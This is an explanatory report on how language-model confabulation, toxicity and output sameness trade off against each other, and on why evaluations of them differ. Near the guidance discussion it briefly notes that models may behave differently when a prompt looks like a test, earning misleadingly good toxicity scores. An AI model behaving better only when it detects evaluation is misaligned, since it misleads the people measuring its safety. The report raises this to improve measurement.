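Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for many problems, no program can avoid invalid output and still cover everything valid, however it samples. In their model, a program receives more and more examples of valid text. It also has a possibly infinite list of sets, one of which is the full set of valid texts, but the list doesn't indicate which one. The program must eventually be able to produce every valid text it hasn't received, and nothing invalid.

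Suppose the valid texts are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. If the number 7 is missing from a program's examples, the program can't determine whether 7 is invalid or just hasn't appeared yet. It risks an error if it includes 7 and incomplete coverage if it doesn't. If 7 does appear, the same problem arises with another missing number.

The example also shows how strict this standard is, because validity and full coverage conflict only slightly here. A program that always avoids the smallest number it hasn't seen will eventually stop making errors and will never omit more than one valid number.

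The proof applies to programs that write one token at a time, including language models, but only if they learn from valid examples alone. If they also learn from invalid examples labelled as such, full coverage without errors becomes possible for every such list. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as an argument for human feedback in post-training. In practice, post-training often narrows the range of a model's outputs, so the feedback would probably have to reward coverage as well as validity. The paper's definition of hallucination excludes false facts learned from training data, but NIST's definition of confabulation would include them.

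Later work measured coverage as a percentage instead of all or nothing. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) builds on the pair's earlier proof that a program can eventually avoid errors and still produce half of the valid texts, counted along a fixed ranking. Half is the best possible guarantee because the other half may appear as examples before the program can produce them.

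A program that covers half of the valid texts overall can still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for some lists of possible sets, every program that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of related texts almost empty. A chatbot with such a gap could write many kinds of stories but almost none about a particular subject. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they add that when texts vary along two or more dimensions, there may be no single program that is best for every possible set, so a designer may have to choose which set to cover well.

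Allowing more errors doesn't necessarily increase coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs a collection of sets for which a program can eventually avoid errors but can't guarantee that it will produce more than a negligible share of the valid texts. Allowing it to make errors forever doesn't improve that guarantee. These later results concern the worst possible order of examples over unlimited time, so they don't predict how often a real chatbot will be wrong.

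### Changes that improve variety without adding errors

*Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (2026) describes DAST, a method that coordinates several answers without changing the probabilities for any one of them. Suppose a model names each of the museum's two founders with a probability of 50%. With independent draws, two visitors hear the same name half the time. Coordinated draws could always give them different names, although each visitor would still have a 50% chance of hearing each name. The expected share of false answers stays the same, so the method adds variety but doesn't reduce confabulation.

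Training can improve quality and diversity together. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for good responses that also differed in meaning. On five benchmarks for creative writing and following instructions, the outputs were better and more novel than those of models trained for quality alone. The method also worked on competition mathematics, which is closer to a test of confabulation than story ratings are because a program can check the answers.

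In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective to favour coverage of the reference text. This increased coverage in most of their experiments. A developer can then lower the temperature to remove low-probability errors from a model that started with a wider range of outputs.

Methods meant to reduce confabulation also differ in their effect on variety. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three:

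- **Chain of Verification** makes a model question and revise its own draft. It increased the variety of wording in stories by about 2% to 8%.
- **DoLa** compares predictions from different layers of the model and favours tokens that gain support in later layers. It reduced variety in the same stories by about 2% to 8%.
- **Retrieval** adds relevant documents to the prompt. It had little consistent effect on the variety of techniques in computer programs.

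These tests show that a method designed to reduce confabulation doesn't necessarily make outputs more alike. They measured creativity, not false statements, so they don't show whether Chain of Verification also reduced confabulation in the same outputs.

### Removing toxicity can remove dialects

Reducing toxicity can make homogenization worse when the data used to recognise abuse contains errors. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that early methods for removing toxicity made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minorities. The training data for these methods too often associated harmless dialect, or words such as "gay" and "Muslim", with toxicity, so the methods steered models away from that dialect and those subjects as well as from abuse.

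Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar trade-off in 2021. Methods that improved scores on RealToxicityPrompts also reduced models' coverage of text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Both studies tested models that predate today's chatbots, so they don't show whether current methods have the same effect.

Toxicity filters may continue to suppress harmless language. A training-data filter with Perspective API's bias against African American English removes harmless examples of the dialect before a model can learn from them. A filter on a chatbot's output doesn't change what the model has learned, but it can still block harmless replies. Judging responses by a written standard of whether they demean people should cause fewer such errors than using a classifier that reacts to individual words.

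To find out, a developer would have to test harmless text in several dialects before and after each safety change, because a lower toxicity score alone wouldn't show the loss.

Homogenization can also make a model look less toxic than it is. RealToxicityPrompts samples 25 outputs per prompt and measures how many prompts produce at least one toxic output. If 2% of a model's outputs are toxic and they vary independently, about 40% of prompts do. If the model always gives the same output to a given prompt, only 2% do. A developer could therefore improve the score by making the model more repetitive, without reducing the share of outputs that are toxic.

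### More truthful answers and weaker refusals

Reducing confabulation can also weaken safeguards against toxicity. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that making models more factual often weakened their refusal of unsafe requests. Some internal components carried information about both hallucination and refusal, so training that changed one could affect the other. This overlap is plausible because a model may decline a question when it lacks the answer or when the answer would be harmful.

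The researchers separated the two kinds of information and restricted further training so that it didn't change how the model refuses requests. They report that this preserved refusals without increasing hallucination, so the conflict may be avoidable. Unsafe requests include polite requests for help with a crime, so weaker refusals don't necessarily mean more toxic language.

### When the checker shares the mistake

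Similarity between models can make confabulation harder to detect. Suppose the museum asks two models the same question and accepts an answer only if they agree. Each model is wrong 20% of the time. The table compares a pair of models whose errors are independent with a pair that tends to make the same mistakes.

| | Independent models | Similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Second model is wrong when the first is wrong | 20% | 60% |
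| Both give the same answer when both are wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Share of the first model's errors that the check catches | 93% | 64% |
| Share of accepted answers that are false | 2% | 9% |

The first two rows are assumptions, but the 33% and 60% in the second row match the random baseline and the measured rate that Kim, Garg and colleagues reported for one leaderboard. The check with similar models still reduces the share of false answers from 20% to 9%, but a user who treated the two models as independent would expect 2% and trust their agreement too much.

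Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check, because semantic entropy can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time. *HACK* (2025) found such errors in Mistral models, and more of them at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a mistake look more certain.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that raising the sampling temperature generally made answers more varied in meaning but didn't consistently improve the detection of hallucinations. Some of the added variation was unrelated to whether the original answer was false.

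A better check uses evidence from outside the models. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a judge that reads the full text of sources. On more than 120 claims, it agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which reads only search-result snippets. The judge is still a language model and can misread a document, but it doesn't have to rely on its own memory, which may contain the same error as the answer it is checking.

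### What a combined score would hide

Reducing one of these risks sometimes makes another worse, but no two of them conflict in every case. Lowering the temperature of a model whose most probable answers are right reduces confabulation but makes its outputs more alike, though better training can improve both accuracy and variety. Removing toxicity reduces variety when a classifier mistakes dialect for abuse. Making a model more accurate can weaken its refusals, although careful training may prevent this. Reducing homogenization can sometimes help reduce confabulation, because models that make different mistakes can check each other better.

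A single score would hide these differences. Suppose a museum tests three versions of its chatbot and averages the rates of false answers, hateful answers and unwanted repetition:

| Version | False | Hateful | Repetitive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| Lower temperature | 14% | 4% | 42% | 20% |
| Stronger toxicity filter | 20% | 1% | 39% | 20% |

All three versions have the same average score, but the museum might prefer the second for questions about its history and the original for writing poems. The third gives the fewest hateful answers, but even its separate scores don't show whether the extra repetition comes from blocking harmless replies in one dialect, which would harm only the visitors who use that dialect.

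## Why is it hard to compare models on these risks?

The museum could compare three versions of its chatbot because it gave them all the same test. Published figures for different models rarely come from the same test. Two evaluators can each test one chatbot correctly and still report toxicity rates that differ by a factor of 20.

### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social science measurement, much like measuring democracy or media bias. They distinguish four levels:

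- **Background concept:** everything that people mean by a word such as "demeaning"
- **Systematized concept:** one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can see
- **Measurement instruments:** the classifiers, instructions for raters and scoring rules that put the definition into practice
- **Measurements:** the resulting scores.

To measure text that demeans social groups, an evaluator first chooses the groups and lists the patterns that count, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The evaluator then decides who will look for those patterns. Linguists are good at recognising them, members of the groups know how such remarks come across, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. The evaluator must also choose the prompts that will produce the text.

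Suppose two evaluators receive the same 1,000 answers from the museum's chatbot, ten for each of 100 prompts. Twenty answers compare a group to animals or a disease. Another 20 contain slurs or call people with disabilities "inspirational", a pattern that Wallach and colleagues say an evaluator might overlook. The first evaluator counts only the comparisons as toxic and reports that 2% of answers are toxic. The second counts all 40 as toxic and, as in RealToxicityPrompts, reports the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer. If each of the 40 came from a different prompt, that share is 40%.

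The table shows other places where evaluators can part.

| Choice | One evaluator | Another evaluator | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Counts every false answer | Counts only confident false answers | The second reports less confabulation |
| Prompts | Uses visitors' real questions | Writes prompts to provoke abuse | The second reports more toxicity |
| Language | Tests in English | Tests in English and Hindi | Depends on both the model and the grader |
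| Sampling | Takes one answer at a temperature of 0 | Takes 25 answers at a temperature of 1 | The second usually finds more variety and more rare faults |
| Grader | Asks members of the targeted group | Uses a general classifier | Can go either way |
| Combination | Averages all answers | Takes the worst answer to each prompt | The second reports more toxicity |

These choices also interact. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that are easy for people and used a judge model, Claude Fable 5.2, to examine the failures. The judge found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, 14% by Google's and 7% by OpenAI's. With a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%.

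NIST's short definition of confabulation covers only confidently stated errors, so an evaluator who applied it strictly would exclude many more of Anthropic's errors than OpenAI's. How many more would depend on the judge. Most of these errors were mistakes in reading images, so the percentages illustrate the problem but don't measure confabulation.

Wallach and colleagues describe seven ways to question whether a score measures what it should. The table applies them to the three risks.

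| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | A toxicity test that ignores slurs does not |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else? | A confabulation test that marks only the final answer misses invented citations |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Two tests of factual recall should give similar results |
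| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | A homogenization score should not mainly reflect text length |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what people already know? | If users often complain about demeaning text, high scores should go with complaints |
| Predictive | Do the results predict something outside the test? | Scores for demeaning answers should help predict which prompts mentioned the groups |
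| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | A filter might block a disabled visitor's request for help writing about their own life |

Many evaluators don't explicitly define what they are measuring. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts. If evaluators wrote their definitions down, readers could see where two tests differ and people outside machine learning could challenge the definitions, although the tests still wouldn't be comparable.

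### The model and the product

A model can score differently under the same name depending on the search tools, instructions and filters that a product adds to it. Search lets models answer nearly every SimpleQA question, xAI blamed old instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts, and a moderation filter raised Mistral Large's AILuminate grade.

A model's name can come to refer to a different model. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while building their benchmark. Before the final tests, Google retired that model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash out. An evaluator who missed the change would have published the newer model's score under the older name.

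Many models also let users choose how much the model reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 35.3% of the exam's groups of related tasks without error at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. That 32-point gap is wider than the 25-point gap between Sonnet 5.5 at its best and the top model.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists further causes of variation. Companies that host the same model may limit how much text it can process, or store its numbers less precisely. Answers can vary even at a temperature of 0 because of how a host batches requests. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. This is a serious problem for measuring toxicity, because a model that is polite only in tests would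 get a misleadingly good score.

Evaluators need to say how they count refusals, because the choice affects the score. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts, although the tasks were harmless. The researchers counted these refusals as failures, which lowered the model's score for error-free groups from 67.4% to 63.0%. A toxicity test would normally count a refusal as safe, and a confabulation test would count it as an abstention. A homogenization test might record many refusals with nearly the same wording. A stricter filter could therefore improve a product's toxicity score while making its answers look more alike.

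### How much of the difference is chance?

If a model gives 10 toxic outputs in 500 independent trials, its rate is 2%. The usual formula for a 95% range gives:

2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.8% to 3.2%

Suppose one model produces 10 toxic outputs out of 500, a rate of 2%, and another produces 15 out of 500, a rate of 3%. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.9, so evaluators can't tell from this test which model is more toxic. If they repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2% and 3%, they would need about 3,800 outputs from each model.

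The formula fails when a model produces no toxic outputs, because the range then has no width. The Wilson interval, which Kelly and colleagues use for scores of 100%, avoids this problem. For no toxic outputs in 500 trials, it runs from 0% to about 0.8%, so the model could still produce a toxic output about once in every 130 trials.

Both calculations assume 500 unrelated trials. Many tests instead use a small number of prompts several times each, and the range then depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Imagine 20 prompts with 25 answers each, where all ten toxic answers came from the same prompt:

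| Question | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model toxic on these 20 prompts? | 0.5 points | 1.0% to 3.0% |
| What if all 500 answers were unrelated? | 0.6 points | 0.8% to 3.2% |
| How often is it toxic on prompts of this kind? | 2.0 points | 0% to 5.9% |

The third range is widest because another set of 20 prompts might contain two troublesome ones, or none. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication that draws this distinction for accuracy, calling performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who tests a chatbot on a few dozen prompts and claims that it is rarely toxic needs to use the wider range.

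NIST also tested a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. On results from 22 language models, it often gave narrower ranges than simple averaging, but it required more assumptions. It also separated variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions, which an average score does not show. For example, a set of models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their results varied less when they repeated the same question but more from one question to another. The three benchmarks in the study measure knowledge and reasoning, so the method may not work equally well for toxicity.

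### Homogenization has no rate per answer

Evaluators can measure sameness only by comparing answers with each other. Fifty answers to one prompt form 1,225 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each answer belongs to 49 of them. Using 1,225 as the sample size when calculating a 95% confidence interval would make the result look far more certain than it is. A better method is to resample whole prompts at random, with all their answers, and see how much the score changes. Kelly and colleagues use this method, called a clustered bootstrap, for their groups of related tasks.

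The choice of prompts can affect a score more than the choice of model. If a chatbot's answers have an average similarity of 1.0 on factual questions and 0.6 on poems, it scores 0.8 on a test with equal numbers of each and 0.64 on a test with 90% poems.

A model's average similarity to other models depends on which models are included. If model A has a similarity of 0.9 with model B and 0.6 with model C, its average is 0.75. Without C, A's average is 0.9. The number of answers also affects scores, since a Vendi score can't exceed the number of answers in the sample. Two homogenization scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same prompts, measure, number of answers and set of models.

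### One try and sixteen tries

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how consistently a model is right over repeated tries. Their exam has 136 groups of four closely related prompts, and each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. From these answers, they calculated the chance that all 16 answers would be correct if four were drawn at random for each prompt in a group.

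This is a demanding standard. If a model gets five of its six answers to a prompt right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is:

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 ≈ 33%

Here C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. The researchers multiply the results for the four prompts, so a low result on one prompt lowers the score for the whole group.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
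|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% (±6.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% (±7.6) |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra with one try and 29.4 points behind with 16 tries. The ranges for the second- and third-place models overlap almost completely, so the order of those two models could be due to chance.

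Much of the drop comes from requiring all 16 tries to succeed. If each try had an independent 97.8% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than that because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed every time, and the other half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

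If a chatbot is always wrong about the same ten museums, staff can find and correct those answers, but they can't if its errors fall on different museums each day. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In the researchers' tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly, findings they call preliminary. They also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make a model look overconfident when it is confidently right, which would inflate a measure of confabulation.

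The exam overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in their panel had got wrong. People working without tools on one prompt from each group got 91% right. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and only 12 of the 544 prompts test whether a model recognises that something didn't happen or doesn't exist. The results show how much testing a model only once can miss, but they don't rank models on confabulation, toxicity or homogenization.

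### Adding people to the test

Testers who use a fixed list of prompts can't follow up on a suspicious answer. NIST (2025) addressed this in the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which combined three kinds of test. NIST used prepared prompts in model testing, asked people to make an application break its rules in red teaming, and asked people to use it for a realistic purpose in field testing.

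One task, planning a trip, tested for the risk that a model confidently states false information. The prepared prompts were five ordinary questions about a visit to Baltimore. Red teamers instead tried to get the model to invent landmarks or give impossible routes, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. The table gives NIST's example scores for validity and reliability, where 10 is the highest risk. The last row is calculated from the others.

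| Test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application with a different task. Scores within a column also vary widely by type of test. The travel planner's risk score was four times as high in red teaming as in model testing, while the meal planner's was highest on the prepared prompts. The scores also reflect how useful and relevant the answers were, so they aren't confabulation rates. In each example, the overall score equals the highest of the three results, so averaging them would give a lower score from the same data.

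Users and experts can also disagree. In field testing of the travel planner, the risk score was 1.67 based on users' ratings and 3.06 based on expert annotators' labels. Users may have missed false information, or the experts may have applied a stricter standard.

Even with yes-or-no judgements, the violation rate can depend on how an evaluator treats uncertain cases. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell in the other 111 cases. The violation rate is 29% if the evaluator drops the uncertain cases, 25% if the evaluator counts them as acceptable and 40% if the evaluator counts them as violations.

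### What official guidance covers

AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST accepted comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. Researchers at Princeton University say NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty.

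In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the draft version. The network's guidance asks evaluators to use the same grading rules for every model, but allows different prompts if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Anyone who adjusts prompts this way should report results only on questions that weren't used to adjust them.

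Both documents mainly cover capability, meaning what a model can do. The network explicitly leaves out tests of safeguards and of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Almost any language model can write an insult or repeat a metaphor, so users need to know how often it does. Confabulation involves both capability and propensity, because it depends on whether a model can produce the correct answer and how likely it is to guess when it can't. The guidance on settings and statistics still applies to all three risks, but evaluators have to look elsewhere for advice on choosing prompts that represent real use.

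NIST's other recent work doesn't yet fill this gap. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft, sets out four stages for designing a customised assessment. A museum could use it to build a test that suits its visitors, but a customised test is harder to compare with anyone else's. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the first phase of NIST's new testing programme will cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

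### What developers publish

Leading developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report that describes the model's safety tests and their results. Each developer chooses which tests to include, so two cards may have few tests in common. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results that developers and outside evaluators had published for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers could not check it against another party's score.

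When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 52% of cases. Missing details make such differences hard to explain. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the form of the prompt. When a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a result, outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none. These figures describe a shared database, so some of the missing settings may appear in the text of a system card, but a reader would have to find them and match them to the right score.

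NIST has drafted templates for describing models and datasets more uniformly, with comments due by September 16, 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. NIST explains in the draft that the templates' few requirements would apply only to organisations that claim to follow them. A developer could still leave out a toxicity rate or a measure of variety.

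### What a comparable result should state

For any of the three risks, a reader needs at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test and the company that hosted it
- any search tools, system instructions and filters that were active
- the definition, the prompts or a sample of them, how the evaluator chose them, and their languages
- the temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts per prompt
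- the grader, its version and instructions, and how often it agreed with people
- the rule for combining results, including refusals and unclear cases, and a range of uncertainty.

Each risk also needs some figures of its own. The table can serve as a checklist for reading two system cards side by side.

| Risk | Figures to look for | Misreading they prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Numbers of right, wrong and missing answers; treatment of hesitant answers | Mistaking a model that rarely answers for one that knows a lot |
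| Toxicity | Share of all outputs and share of prompts with a toxic output; wrongly refused harmless requests | Mistaking a model that refuses too much for one that answers politely |
| Homogenization | Measure of variety; number of answers per prompt; models in the comparison; results for people on the same prompts | Mistaking a narrow set of prompts for a narrow model |
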